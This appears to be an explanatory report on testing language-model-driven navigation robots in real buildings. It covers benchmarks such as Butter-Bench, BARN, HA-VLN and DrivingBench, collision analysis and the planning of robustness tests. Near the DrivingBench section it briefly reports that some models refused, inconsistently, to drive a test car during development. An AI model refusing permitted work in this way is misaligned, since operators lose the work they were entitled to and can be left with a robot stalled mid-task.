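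CLASH had no collisions in eight of the ten scenes. In the other two, the robot hit parts of stairs that were lower than the plane its laser scanned. The mapping software marked that floor as free, and CLASH had no rule for rejecting waypoints that a wheeled robot couldn't reach. The guarantee of Hafez and colleagues assumes that the sensors detect obstacles, which the laser didn't do in these two scenes. A safety layer using the same laser data would have missed the steps too.

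Wang, Sheng and colleagues recommend collision checking, emergency stops and low speeds for any such robot operating around people. They say their own runs were a controlled study and don't show that the robots are ready for open shared spaces.

### Homes were no easier

The team found that the robot did not do clearly better in homes than elsewhere, even though the standard simulated training data come mostly from homes. They attribute this to current models generalizing poorly, even to the kind of place that dominates their training.

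Another possible explanation is that real homes may have narrower gaps and more objects on the floor than libraries do, which could cancel out the benefit of familiar rooms. Each system also had only ten runs per scene, so a moderate advantage would be hard to notice. It is safer for a buyer not to expect good results in a particular home just because a system was trained on homes.

Even a ten-scene test leaves out a great deal and can easily miss a surface that trips a robot. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a walking robot from the company Fauna Robotics that handled almost every surface until it tripped on a thick-textured, high-friction carpet. The company then bought a lot of carpets.

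### Which difference between the systems mattered?

Wang, Sheng and colleagues warn against concluding that hierarchical systems transfer to real buildings and monolithic ones don't, because CLASH and JanusVLN differed in much more than architecture. CLASH had a view in all directions, a laser scanner, a map and a memory of earlier places. It also used a language model with 72 billion parameters, whereas JanusVLN builds on one with 7 billion.

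The missing experiment would change these factors one at a time. The easiest first step is to repeat JanusVLN's 100 runs with a safety layer that uses the robot's existing laser scanner. If the 51 runs that ended in collisions then succeeded as often as the others, JanusVLN would reach about 45%, close to CLASH, which would suggest that missing obstacle detection was the main cause. If the robot instead stopped in front of each obstacle and stayed there, its success rate would remain near 22%, and the model's choice of route would be the more likely cause.

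To measure the value of the panoramic camera, a second set of runs could limit CLASH to a single forward view but keep its laser and map. To test the architecture, a team would need to train one model in two versions, one that outputs steps and one that outputs waypoints, and give both the same cameras, laser data and safety layer. The waypoint version would use the map to drive, and any remaining difference in results would come from dividing the work between the model and the map-based driving.

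Some other evidence favors waypoints. The survey cites work by Kåsene and colleagues, who found that language models struggled more when outputting low-level steps than when choosing among waypoints. The case for measured geometry is stronger. CLASH's 7% collision rate is hard to explain without the laser scanner, and its few collisions happened where the laser missed the obstacle.

### StereoNav and the value of knowing where the goal is

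A monolithic system from May 2026 did much better than JanusVLN on a real robot, though it had extra help. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models and more training data are bringing smaller and smaller gains. They blame weak spatial grounding, meaning a poor link between the words of an instruction and positions around the robot. They think unsteady camera pictures and incomplete instructions make this link fail.

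In simulation, strong motion blur cut JanusVLN's success rate by about 90% in relative terms. The Tongji team noticed more blur in their real pictures than in the simulator, so blur may have contributed to JanusVLN's collapse, although nobody measured how much.

To examine the instructions, Wang, Fang and colleagues took 100 successful and 100 failed simulated runs of another model, StreamVLN. They used three large language models to check whether each instruction left the direction of travel unclear. On average, the models flagged about 23% of the instructions from successful runs and 48% of those from failed runs. This is a correlation, and complicated routes may be harder both to describe and to follow. Still, it suggests that some failures begin with an instruction that a person might also misunderstand.

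The team's own system, StereoNav, has about 3 billion parameters and uses two side-by-side cameras to estimate depth. It also receives the approximate position of the goal. Software draws a red dot on each camera picture where the goal should be, or at the left or right edge if the goal is out of view, and updates the dot as the robot moves.

The developers tested StereoNav themselves on a Unitree G1 humanoid in an office, a gym, a lobby and an outdoor area. They gave each system five instructions per site and ran each instruction three times, for 60 runs per system. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 1.5 m of the goal. StereoNav's success rate averaged 60.6%, compared with 24.3% for StreamVLN, the best fine-tuned competitor, and about 13% for JanusVLN.

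The JanusVLN figure is useful because it comes from a second team, which used another robot in other buildings. The stricter distance would lower the figure somewhat, but both teams found that JanusVLN lost most of the performance it had shown in simulation. Each team was also promoting a competing system.

StereoNav's lead is harder to interpret because the comparison on the real robot does not separate better perception from better information about the goal. One of its instructions said that the goal was about 7 m ahead and 1 m to the left, and a separate language model turned such phrases into a position for the red dot. The competing models cannot take a position as input. When the developers added the dot to a simple version of StereoNav in simulation, its success rate rose from 34.4% to 52.3%, a larger gain than they report for the second camera or the depth training.

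The dot also has to be in roughly the right place. In simulation, a version of StereoNav succeeded in 72.8% of runs when the position was exact and 65.4% when it was wrong by 1.4 m on average. An inaccurate position can be worse than none. With an average error of 2 m, StereoNav's success rate fell to 50.6%, while JanusVLN scores 60.5% on the same unseen houses without being given a position.

A warehouse system that stores the coordinates of every shelf could give the robot an accurate goal position, but a hospital visitor asking for the nearest toilet couldn't. StereoNav's developers acknowledge that it doesn't yet work without a goal position. Because StereoNav receives this extra information, its best simulated score of 81.1% is not comparable with the 77.4% that Robostral Navigate reached from instructions alone.

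StereoNav shows that a monolithic system can succeed in more than half of its runs in real places, which weakens any claim that the architecture alone caused JanusVLN's 22% success rate. StereoNav's results for the physical robot don't include a collision rate, so they don't establish whether the system is safe.

### Butter-Bench, where people used the same robot

In both of those tests, a developer compared its own system with others. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs instead tested six prompted models built by other companies. Andon Labs has collaborated with Anthropic, which made one of the six.

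The test used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and conventional software for mapping and obstacle avoidance. The language model operated this software through tools that let it drive a set distance, turn, take a photo, look at a map, send the robot to a point on the map and message people. The tasks were parts of an errand to deliver butter in an office, such as finding packages near the exit or bringing the butter to someone. Each model attempted six tasks five times, for 180 runs in total, all at one site.

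Although the robot had a map of the office, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed only 40% of its runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37%, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 30%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick completed 7%.

Sharrock and colleagues also had three people steer the robot through a web page with the same tools. They averaged 95% without knowing the tasks or the office layout beforehand. The Tongji test lacks this valuable comparison. Since people succeeded with the same camera, map and motors, the hardware can't be the main reason the models failed.

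In one task, the robot had to reach the kitchen in moves of no more than 4 m, so the model had to choose several intermediate points. The models repeatedly placed these points on a straight line to the kitchen that passed through walls. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five attempts, but the team thinks this was luck, because the model's failed moves caused the robot to drift around a corner until the kitchen was less than 4 m away.

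A hierarchical design is limited because conventional planning software can stop a robot from driving through a wall but can't turn a bad series of waypoints into a good one. On another task, the user was no longer at the desk marked on the map, and the robot was supposed to notice and then ask or look elsewhere. None of the models did this in any of their 30 runs.

Stairs were a hazard here too. During development, a model would drive the robot down a flight of stairs until the team added to the prompt that the robot had wheels. Later, a model drove the robot toward some stairs to photograph them and warn the staff, but misjudged the distance and sent it over the edge. These falls and the Tongji collisions are good reasons to mark stairs as forbidden on the map, or to fit a floor-facing sensor, instead of relying on the model to recognize stairs.

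The team also tested Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained further for use in robots. It completed 27% of its runs, a lower share than the general Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison doesn't show whether the extra training helped, because Google hasn't said which version of Gemini it started from, and its response times resemble those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All six models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports on a test that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis released in November 2026. All nine models got full marks for steering a humanoid around packages in a warehouse, in scenes with changed layouts and lighting. But the warehouse was simulated, and each model had five practice runs per task, during which it could save notes for later. A new physical test with human operators would show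 how much of the gap to 95% remains.

### Robots that explore the building first

Some developers let the robot explore before giving it a task. *VLN-Zero* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-legged Unitree Go2 in an unfamiliar flat of about 30 m². A general vision-language model chose where to go, and the robot built a labelled map in less than ten minutes. It then went to a bookshelf and returned to a coffee table in about three minutes.

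This was a return trip, the kind of task that CLASH failed all ten times. Bhatt and colleagues present it as a demonstration of one errand at one site and give no success rate for the robot. Their system succeeded in 42.4% of runs in simulated houses, so one completed errand is little evidence of how reliable it would be in the flat.

Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a more recent demonstration from Stanford University and Caltech, whose HomeBody system uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to direct a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot explored an unfamiliar kitchen, measuring it with cameras and a laser scanner. The system used these measurements to build a simulated copy of the room that recorded where things were, even when they were out of view. The robot then threw away spoiled milk and found some tablets in a drawer.

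Storing a copy of the room addresses the cause of many of JanusVLN's collisions, which happened because the system lost track of obstacles once they left the camera's view. However, the developers have shown only two tasks, both in one laboratory kitchen, and the robot stands still while it waits for Astra's reply. Their videos, some sped up fourteen times, don't give a failure rate.

Exploring first also changes what a test should measure. A building manager may not need a robot that can follow instructions as soon as it arrives, and ten minutes of mapping is a short wait for better results. A fair test would then include the exploration in every run, count the times the robot got stuck or hit something while mapping, and repeat the errands after someone had moved the furniture.

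## Clutter and moving people

Clutter leaves a robot less room for error in its position, and moving people leave it less time to correct its course. In an empty hall, a robot can be 20 cm off its route or a second late in changing course and still arrive safely. In a cluttered storeroom, being 20 cm off can put it into a shelf, and in a busy corridor, someone can step into its path within a second.

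### Fitting through a doorway in 25 cm steps

R2R-CE's commands move the robot 25 cm forward or turn it by 15°. Because the model can't choose an angle in between, the nearest available heading may be up to 7.5° from the right one. For every metre the robot advances at that heading, it drifts sideways by

$$100\text{ cm} \times \tan 7.5^\circ \approx 13\text{ cm}.$$

A robot 50 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway. If it starts on the centre line with the worst heading, four forward commands move it 13 cm sideways, and a fifth makes it hit the frame. The 20 cm robot in R2R-CE has 30 cm to spare on each side, so it can drive more than two metres at the same heading without touching the frame. A model can therefore do well on the benchmark with headings that would make a delivery robot hit the door frame.

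The forward steps add another error. Suppose the doorway is in the side wall of a corridor, and the robot has to stop level with the middle of it before turning. With 25 cm steps, it may stop up to 12.5 cm too early or too late, which leaves 2.5 cm of clearance on one side. If its heading is also 7.5° off towards that side, it uses up that clearance in less than one forward step.

These are worst cases. If all heading errors up to 7.5° are equally likely, the average drift is about half as large. The model can also correct the drift by turning the robot 15° the other way. Turning after every step keeps the robot within about 3 cm of the line, but doubles the number of commands. The model also has to detect a drift of a few centimetres in a camera image. Using a planner that measures the door frame to steer the robot through avoids the problem, as long as the planner can steer in finer steps.

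A simulator can miss such collisions. *HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) varied the step length of BEVBert, a trained navigation network, in simulated houses with people in them. When the simulator checked for collisions only at the end of each step, lengthening the steps from 25 cm to 1 m seemed to help. Success rose from 21% to 26%, and the collision rate fell from 55% to 26%. But the robot could pass through an obstacle in the middle of a long step. When the simulator checked every 25 cm, success with 1 m steps dropped almost to zero. A collision rate from a simulator therefore means little unless the paper explains how often the simulator checks.

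### Missed obstacles and identical doors

Failing to detect a chair leg between two laser beams or stairs below the laser's plane, as in the earlier examples, is more serious in clutter because the robot has to drive closer to everything. A developer can compensate for gaps in the readings by treating each obstacle as larger than it is. But adding 15 cm to each side of the 80 cm doorway leaves only 50 cm, so the 50 cm robot can no longer get through.

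If a glass door returns no sensor reading, a larger margin around detected obstacles doesn't help. The developer has to mark the door on a map or add a sensor that detects glass, such as an ultrasonic one.

Similar-looking landmarks cause wrong turns even when the sensors work. If an instruction says "take the third door on the left" and a linen trolley hides the second, a model that counts the visible doors will choose the fourth. Clutter also changes, so a route that worked in the morning may fail once someone moves the trolley.

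### What the BARN courses show about tight spaces

BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) is an annual competition in which robots have to drive through dense obstacle courses without hitting anything. Every team uses the same wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, with a laser scanner that measures in one plane. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) reports on the fifth edition, held in Vienna in June 2026.

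Seventeen teams entered the simulated qualifier, which used 50 courses that the teams had not been given, with ten runs on each. The score for a run was

$$s = \mathbb{I}[\text{success}] \cdot \frac{OT}{\mathrm{clip}(AT,\; 2\,OT,\; 8\,OT)}.$$

$AT$ is the time the robot took, and $OT$ is the time it would need for the shortest path at its top speed of 2 m/s. The clip function replaces any time below $2\,OT$ with $2\,OT$ and any time above $8\,OT$ with $8\,OT$. A successful run therefore scores between 0.125 and 0.5, and a collision or a failure to reach the goal scores 0.

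Four teams competed in the final. The organizers built three courses from 200 cardboard boxes, each with an obvious passage that left only a few centimetres around the robot. On each course, a team made one "cold" attempt without tuning its software to the course, then five timed attempts with tuning allowed between them. Only the best three results per course counted. A person also drove each course by remote control for comparison.

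| Team | Simulated score (maximum 0.5) | Counted successes | Successes in all attempts | Time compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 18 | 5.1 times |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 18 | 2.9 times |
| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 18 | 2.6 times |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 18 | – |

UFAM + INDT completed none of the physical courses, although its simulation score implies that it succeeded in at least 96% of its simulated runs, since no run can score more than 0.5. The four teams together succeeded in 17 of 72 physical attempts. Not every failure was due to navigation, since wireless interference kept EW-Glab from connecting to its robot for most of its session on the third course.

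One in 12 of the cold attempts succeeded, which is the result most relevant to an unfamiliar building. Xiao and colleagues conclude that no software yet adapts to new obstacle layouts without manual tuning. A hospital can't have an engineer adjust the planner each time the cleaners move the beds. A hierarchical system depends on such a planner, so even if its language model picks the right waypoint, the planner's settings may be wrong for the gap that leads there.

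For the second year in a row, all the teams in the physical finals used classical methods without machine learning, so none used a language model. By contrast, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024), the report on the earlier third edition, describes a field that had adopted new machine-learning approaches.

This is not a defeat for language models, because the courses involve no instructions or landmarks and the rules leave little computing power. According to the competition's web page, *ICRA 2026 BARN Challenge* (2026), teams must run everything on the robot, which has a small Intel i3 processor and no graphics processor. A model with billions of parameters could hardly run fast enough on that hardware. A language model could still help choose the planner's settings. Xiao and colleagues recommend self-tuning methods, including APPLV, which does this with a vision-language-action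 model.

The two best teams also tried to keep their robots from passing too close to corners and obstacles, as models fine-tuned on shortest-path examples learn to do. IN2BOT moved its steering target towards the outside of each bend so that the robot started turning early and didn't cut the corner. EW-Glab shifted points on its planned route away from nearby obstacles before optimizing the path. A developer who trains a model on planner-generated routes could change those routes in the same ways, so that the model learns from examples that leave more room.

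### Routes blocked after the instruction was given

A closed door or a bed parked across a corridor can block a robot's route completely. *Navigating Beyond Instructions* (Hong, 2024) introduces a test for this called R2R-UNO, which adds obstructions to routes from the original R2R benchmark. It changes both the pictures and the connections between viewpoints, so the instruction no longer matches the building.

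The best methods of the time had serious difficulty with blocked routes, and Hong concludes that they followed the instruction rigidly instead of adapting. ObVLN, a method trained for obstructed routes, did much better on them without doing worse on open ones. The finding concerns only the choice of route, since R2R doesn't test driving. The methods also date from 2024 or earlier, and a current general model may well be better at finding a way round.

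In a hierarchical system, the size of a blockage determines which component has to respond. If a trolley fills half the corridor, the planner can steer past it to the same waypoint. If a bed fills the whole corridor, the planner can only stop or report that it has found no path, and the command generator has to choose another corridor. The rest of the instruction may then be useless. "Pass the nurses' station and take the second right" assumes the robot comes from one direction, and from the other end it would have to turn left. The robot therefore needs a map on which to find the destination, or a way to ask for help. In Butter-Bench, when the user had left the marked desk, the models neither found the destination nor asked for help.

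### How far a person walks between two plans

In tests by Hafez and colleagues, GPT-4o produced at most 1.5 plans a second. At that rate, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 0.33 m between plans, and someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 0.93 m. The gap between them can therefore close by about 1.3 m before the model's next command.

| Time between commands | Robot at 0.5 m/s | Person at 1.4 m/s | Gap closes by |
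|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (fast local planner) | 0.05 m | 0.14 m | 0.19 m |
| 0.67 s (GPT-4o in the tests by Hafez and colleagues) | 0.33 m | 0.93 m | 1.27 m |
| 2 s (main model in Robostral Navigate) | 1.00 m | 2.80 m | 3.80 m |

The delay can be longer than the interval between sensor readings. If someone steps out of a room just after a reading, the model gets no data about them until the next one, 0.67 s later. If the model takes another 0.67 s to reply, the robot first reacts after 1.33 s, when the robot and the person are 2.5 m closer together.

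The robot also needs time to brake, and the person keeps walking while it does. For a delay $t$, robot speed $v_r$, walking speed $v_p$ and braking deceleration $a$, the gap closes by a total of

$$d = (v_r + v_p)\,t + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + v_p\,\frac{v_r}{a}.$$

The first term covers the delay, the second is the robot's braking distance, and the third is the distance the person walks while the robot brakes. With braking at 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.67 s, the total is 2.1 m. A local planner that reacts within 0.1 s reduces it to 1.0 m, but someone who comes out of a side door less than a metre ahead will still reach the robot before it has stopped. Driving more slowly past doors helps because it reduces all three terms.

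Team Robo's BARN entry uses a fast planner to deal with moving obstacles. The planner estimates the position and speed of up to ten obstacles from the laser scans and predicts their movement over the next two seconds in steps of 0.1 s. It then searches for wheel accelerations that keep the robot close to its route and clear of the predicted positions. If an obstacle is moving faster than the robot, the robot passes behind it. If there isn't enough room to steer past, the robot reverses.

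A fast planner can't determine whether the waypoint still makes sense. Suppose the language model sets a waypoint between two people standing apart, who then step together to talk. The planner will stop or look for a way around them, and may keep doing so until the model receives a new image and sets another waypoint. The planner also can't identify one of them as the nurse the robot is supposed to meet.

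The BARN results suggest that avoiding moving obstacles is much less developed than avoiding fixed ones. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a physical arena in which six to ten small iRobot Create robots moved randomly at up to 0.5 m/s. The organizers stood a cylinder about 60 cm tall on each one so that the Jackal's laser could detect it. Most robot vacuum cleaners in real buildings have no such cylinder. The organizers gave a 5% time bonus for clear attempts at avoidance but didn't penalize collisions, so completing the arena is not evidence of safety around people.

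In simulation that year, FSMT had the highest score among static obstacles, 0.4878, but scored zero among moving ones, where RRSL, the winner of the physical courses, scored 0.0001. The highest moving-obstacle score on the competition's leaderboard is Team Robo's 0.1236, from 2026. If the organizers used the same formula as for static courses, Team Robo could have earned that score by succeeding quickly in a quarter of the runs or very slowly in nearly all of them. The organizers have since dropped moving obstacles for the foreseeable future because few teams worked on them.

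### Why stopping is not always safe

The guarantee by Hafez and colleagues relies on the robot always being able to stop, but stopping ensures safety only if every obstacle stands still. A stationary robot can be in the path of a porter pulling a bed backwards, or just inside a fire door when people rush through. A robot that stops 30 cm in front of someone walking at 1.4 m/s leaves them about 0.2 s to react. Developers can try to ensure that the robot is at rest before any contact, which makes the impact milder, but a person can still fall over it.

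Reachability analysis can include moving obstacles by calculating where they might be as well as where the robot might be. Someone who can walk in any direction at up to 1.4 m/s may be anywhere within 2.8 m after two seconds. That area spans the full width of a 2.4 m corridor, so a robot that has to avoid every possible position can't pass. A robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s also can't escape a person determined to walk into it. Developers therefore have to make a narrower assumption, such as that people roughly keep their current speed and direction, and the safety guarantee fails when someone turns round suddenly.

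Derajić uses a form of the method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It gives each state of the robot a value $V(x)$, which is positive if the robot can still avoid a collision and negative if it can't. For collision avoidance the value has a convenient form:

$$V(x) = \ell(x) - r(x), \qquad r(x) \ge 0 .$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the current distance to the obstacle, and $r(x)$ is a correction for how the robot and the obstacle can move. If a robot drives straight at a wall and can only brake, the correction is its braking distance, $v^2/2a$, which is 1.7 m at a speed of 1.3 m/s and a deceleration of 0.5 m/s². When the robot is 1 m from the wall, $V$ is −0.7 m, which means it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

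For real robots and surroundings, calculating $V$ takes too long to repeat with every new sensor reading. Derajić therefore solves many examples in advance and trains a neural network on them. The network learns only the correction, and the software measures the distance directly. Since the correction can't be negative, the system never classifies a position inside a detected obstacle as safe, however inaccurate the network is. But if the network underestimates the correction, the system can still classify a state as safe when the robot is too close to an obstacle or moving too fast to avoid a collision.

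Derajić uses the learned values in two ways. In one, a planner looks a short time ahead and accepts only plans that end in a state from which the robot can continue safely. In the other, a safety layer changes any command that would make the value fall too quickly. This layer calculates a value for each moving obstacle from its position relative to the robot and then combines the values, so the same network works for two people or for five.

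In simulations and on real ground and flying robots, these methods avoided collisions better than methods based on distance alone or hand-designed rules. The advantage was greatest with moving obstacles and when the planner planned only a short time ahead. The tests didn't involve a language model. In principle, a safety layer of this kind could check commands from any source, but its guarantee would cover only obstacles that the sensors detect and that move as the developer assumed.

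### Simulated houses with people in them

HA-VLN 2.0 adds 910 animated figures to the 90 otherwise unoccupied Matterport3D buildings. The figures appear alone or in groups of up to four, and they talk on the phone, climb stairs or chat beside a bar. Dong and colleagues also wrote 16,844 instructions that mention the people and average 112 words, compared with 27 in R2R-CE.

*Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024), which presents the first version of the benchmark, counts a run as successful only if the robot completes the instruction without colliding. This rule is stricter than R2R-CE's.

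BEVBert succeeded in 37% of runs in unseen houses without people and with the usual instructions. With people in the houses, and after training under those conditions, it succeeded in 29%. When the same version also had to follow the long instructions, success fell to 15%. The people and the stricter rule together therefore lowered success by 8 percentage points, and the long instructions lowered it by another 14. Comparing only the 37% with the 15% would overestimate the effect of the people.

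Another test varied the people and kept the instructions the same. Dong and colleagues first removed the additional figures, movements and interactions from their second round of animation, and then replaced the remaining people with plain cylinders:

| In the house | BEVBert success | BEVBert collision rate | ETPNav success | ETPNav collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with added movement and interaction | 15% | 56% | 8% | 71% |
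| People without these additions | 17% | 46% | 10% | 63% |
| Cylinders | 19% | 35% | 14% | 53% |

The systems had more trouble avoiding people than cylinders, and the most trouble with busier people. The team takes this as evidence that the systems don't treat people as generic moving obstacles, but a cylinder may also be easier to get past than a person with an outstretched arm. Even with cylinders, at least a third of the runs included a collision.

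Two systems built on language models did no better. Without training on the new benchmark, NaVid succeeded in 7% of runs in unseen houses and collided in 67%. NaVILA, a vision-language model designed for legged robots, succeeded in 10% and collided in 61%. The runs combined moving people with long instructions, so these scores don't show how much each contributed to the failures.

Training on the benchmark raised BEVBert's success rate from 15% to 21% but only reduced its collision rate from 56% to 55%. The network apparently got better at following the instructions without learning to keep clear of people. ETPNav improved more on both measures, with its success rate rising from 8% to 17% and its collision rate falling from 71% to 58%.

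Collision rates are even higher, up to 85%, in the benchmark's other mode, where the robot jumps between viewpoints. But in that mode, coming within 3 m of a person counts as a collision, so most of these "collisions" would be no more than walking past someone in a room.

The simulated people repeat recorded movements, so unlike real people, they can't step aside for the robot or bend down to look at it. Courteous adults may make a real corridor easier than the simulated one, while a curious child may make it harder. Dong and colleagues also tried their systems on a four-legged Unitree Go2 in an office, a living room, a hallway and a lobby, each with two to four volunteers walking freely. They report that the robot navigated safely in moderate crowds but had difficulty in tight corridors and when several people suddenly converged.

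The best-known follow-up, *HCSG* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), treats people as part of the instruction. For example, a robot may have to stop in front of two people having a discussion, whereas a system that only avoids people would drive around them. When HCSG reaches a waypoint and detects someone, it pauses to record a short series of pictures. One part of the system predicts the person's posture and path, while a vision-language model describes what the person is doing. The navigation network uses both to pick the next waypoint. During training, a penalty discourages routes that come too close to where people are likely to be.

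The team reports that HCSG raised the success rate in unseen houses by 14.3% and cut the collision rate by 34.5%. These appear to be relative changes. Dong and colleagues measured a success rate of 21% and a collision rate of 55% for the retrained BEVBert, and a rise to 24% and a fall to 36% would produce exactly the reported percentages. If so, the drop in collisions is a real advance, but the robot would still fail in three quarters of its runs and collide in more than a third.

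Pausing to observe people could also cause trouble in a real building, because the robot may be standing in their way. Its prediction then goes out of date as it drives. At 0.5 m/s, the robot takes four seconds to reach a waypoint 2 m away, and a pedestrian can walk 5.6 m in that time. If someone appears just after the robot sets off, it will not detect them until it arrives, unless a faster component checks for people between waypoints.

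### A claim that prompted models handle moving agents

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Dynamic Path Navigation for Motion Agents with LLM Reasoning* that prompted models can resolve collisions on their own in dynamic environments. Their tests used floor plans of real buildings, converted into text as either a grid of zeros and ones or a list of obstacle coordinates. The model received the whole plan with a start and a target, and returned a series of points that software joined with straight lines.

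With one simulated agent and one attempt, OpenAI's o3-mini found a valid path in 78.1% of cases. Driving in a straight line from start to target would have succeeded in 37.0%. GPT-4o also scored 37.0% when it received the floor plan as an image, and several models scored below the straight line when they received it as a grid. With repeated attempts, o3-mini reached about 90%. These models are old, and current ones would probably read a floor plan better.

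The claim about moving agents comes from runs with two or three agents. One language model planned every agent's path, so it had the route of every moving obstacle in advance. A hospital robot does not have the routes of the people around it. Scores fell as the number of agents rose, though Zhao and colleagues still consider the results practical.

The agents also reacted late. After two of them collided, the software reported the collision to the model and asked for a new path, up to three times per run. In the more successful of two methods, the model planned again from the original starting point. That method relies on undoing the collision, which a physical robot can't do after knocking someone over. The team measured success and path length, but not how long the model took to reply.

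Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and with complete maps. In one of their examples, a model changes an agent's path when another agent gets in the way. Their results support the claim that a language model can coordinate several simulated agents on a known floor plan, but not that it can steer a robot among people who make their own decisions.

### Driving a real car with a slow model

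*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general models on a real car, a Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while a model computed its next command. Each model had to drive 127 m between rows of cones in an empty parking lot and park in a marked zone, with a safety driver at the brake.

A model could request camera pictures, stop the car or send a motion command. Each motion command set the steering and speed for 5 to 60 seconds, unless a new one replaced it sooner. Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation and was asked to reflect on its mistakes after each failure.

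| Model | Share of the course completed in each attempt | Median time to prepare a motion command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s |

Only Astra finished, on its second attempt, and no other attempt passed the halfway point. Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to reach the parking zone, whereas the team estimates a person would need well under a minute. The scoring was fairly lenient, because a car up to 4 m from the middle of the course still counted as making progress. With a limit of 3 m, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17%.

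The car typically drove about 4 m between taking a picture and accepting the command Astra based on it. One of Grok's commands arrived 17 seconds after the last picture Grok had received, and the car had rolled 7.4 m in that time. Fable avoided this problem mainly by letting its commands expire, so the car stood still while Fable prepared the next one. In one attempt, the car was moving only 15% of the time. However, the steering took about twice as long to respond from a standstill.

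Delay doesn't explain most of the failures, though. Sol replied almost as quickly as Astra but made the least progress. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a diagonal line of cones the lane was on. Sol used the cones' colors to tell left from right, although the colors didn't mark either side. Similar-looking landmarks were again the problem, even on a course with no other source of confusion.

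Astra's successful attempt suggests that driving more slowly and checking the camera more often can partly compensate for the delay. It kept to 0.5–0.8 m/s and requested pictures 33 times, whereas in its first attempt it commanded up to 1.5 m/s and requested pictures 13 times. However, each model had only one conversation, so luck may have influenced the ranking. A Corolla is also harder to position than a delivery robot, because it can't turn on the spot and needed a turning radius of about 16 m.

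The course contained no traffic or pedestrians. Astra's median delay was 4.9 seconds, in which someone walking at 1.4 m/s would cover nearly 7 m. Slowing the robot or taking pictures more often would not make the model fast enough to avoid people by itself. It would need a local planner or safety layer that reacts within a fraction of a second.

During development, some models also refused to drive the car, though not consistently. If a model refuses halfway through an errand, a robot in a corridor stops where it is, so the operator needs a conventional program that can move it out of the way.

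## Choosing test scenarios that would show robustness

A robustness test has to include conditions likely to make a robot fail, in places where the developers could not adjust it beforehand. The seven steps below are one way to plan such a test, and all use the same invented example.

A delivery robot 50 cm wide carries linen and supplies at up to 0.5 m/s. A language model on a remote server turns each request into waypoints, a planner steers the robot to them using a laser scanner and a depth camera, and a safety layer checks every motor command. In the developer's laboratory, the robot completed 46 of 50 deliveries among six fixed boxes. A hospital wants to use the robot in its ward corridors.

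### Step 1: write down the operating domain

The operating domain is the written list of conditions under which the developer claims the robot works. An entry such as "busy hospital corridors" is too vague to test, so each factor needs its own line and a range.

The ranges should come from measurements in the building. Someone can walk the corridors at shift change, during visiting hours and at three in the morning, measuring the free width, light level and network delay. A corridor that is 2.4 m wide on the floor plan may have a gap of only 90 cm when beds line both walls.

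| Factor | In the laboratory | Claimed for the hospital | Levels to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | One room, 6 m by 8 m | Corridors up to 60 m long with junctions and side doors | Three corridors, with the whole plan repeated in each |
| Obstacles | Six fixed boxes | Beds, trolleys and wheelchairs, with gaps of at least 90 cm | Clear; trolleys on one side; beds and trolleys on both sides |
| People | None | Up to six in view, at up to 2 m/s | None; two walking; six, one of them hurrying |
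| Light | Bright ceiling lights | 20 to 1,000 lux, and low sun | Day; night lighting; low sun through the end window |
| Floor | Dry vinyl | Dry or damp vinyl, and entrance mats | Dry; mat; damp |
| Instruction | Step-by-step route | Any request in English from the staff | Route; room name only; casual request |
| Network delay | 0.1 s | Up to 2 s | 0.1 s; 0.5 s; 2 s |

Load and speed aren't in the table because the robot carries its full load and drives at its top permitted speed in every run. A lighter load or lower speed would make the test too easy.

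The list also needs exclusions, with a way to enforce each one. The example excludes ramps, lifts and stairs, which the hospital can mark as forbidden zones on the robot's map. Excluding damp floors would be much harder, because cleaners mop every morning and the robot has no sensor that detects water. A developer who can't cover the full range may still narrow the claim, perhaps to daytime only, and the hospital can then decide whether a daytime robot is worth having.

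### Step 2: reserve sites and freeze the software

People tend to test a robot where they expect it to work, so someone outside the development team should choose the corridors. In the example, the hospital's facilities manager picks three and doesn't tell the developers which ones until the day of the test. Corridors on neighbouring floors often have the same doors, signs and flooring, and testing in three of those would show little more than testing in one, so the manager includes a corridor in an older wing.

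The manager also collects the requests by asking nurses and porters to write down what they would ask the robot to do. They aren't shown examples, because those would lead them towards the developers' wording. The mix of requests matters because success can depend heavily on the type of instruction, as Wang and colleagues found. Hospital staff are likely to name a room and leave the route to the robot. If most of the collected requests do that, most of the test should too.

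Before the first visit, the developers record the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature, the number of earlier pictures in the input and all planner and safety layer settings. They give the manager a copy. If the model runs on another company's servers, they also need a dated version that the provider won't change during the test.

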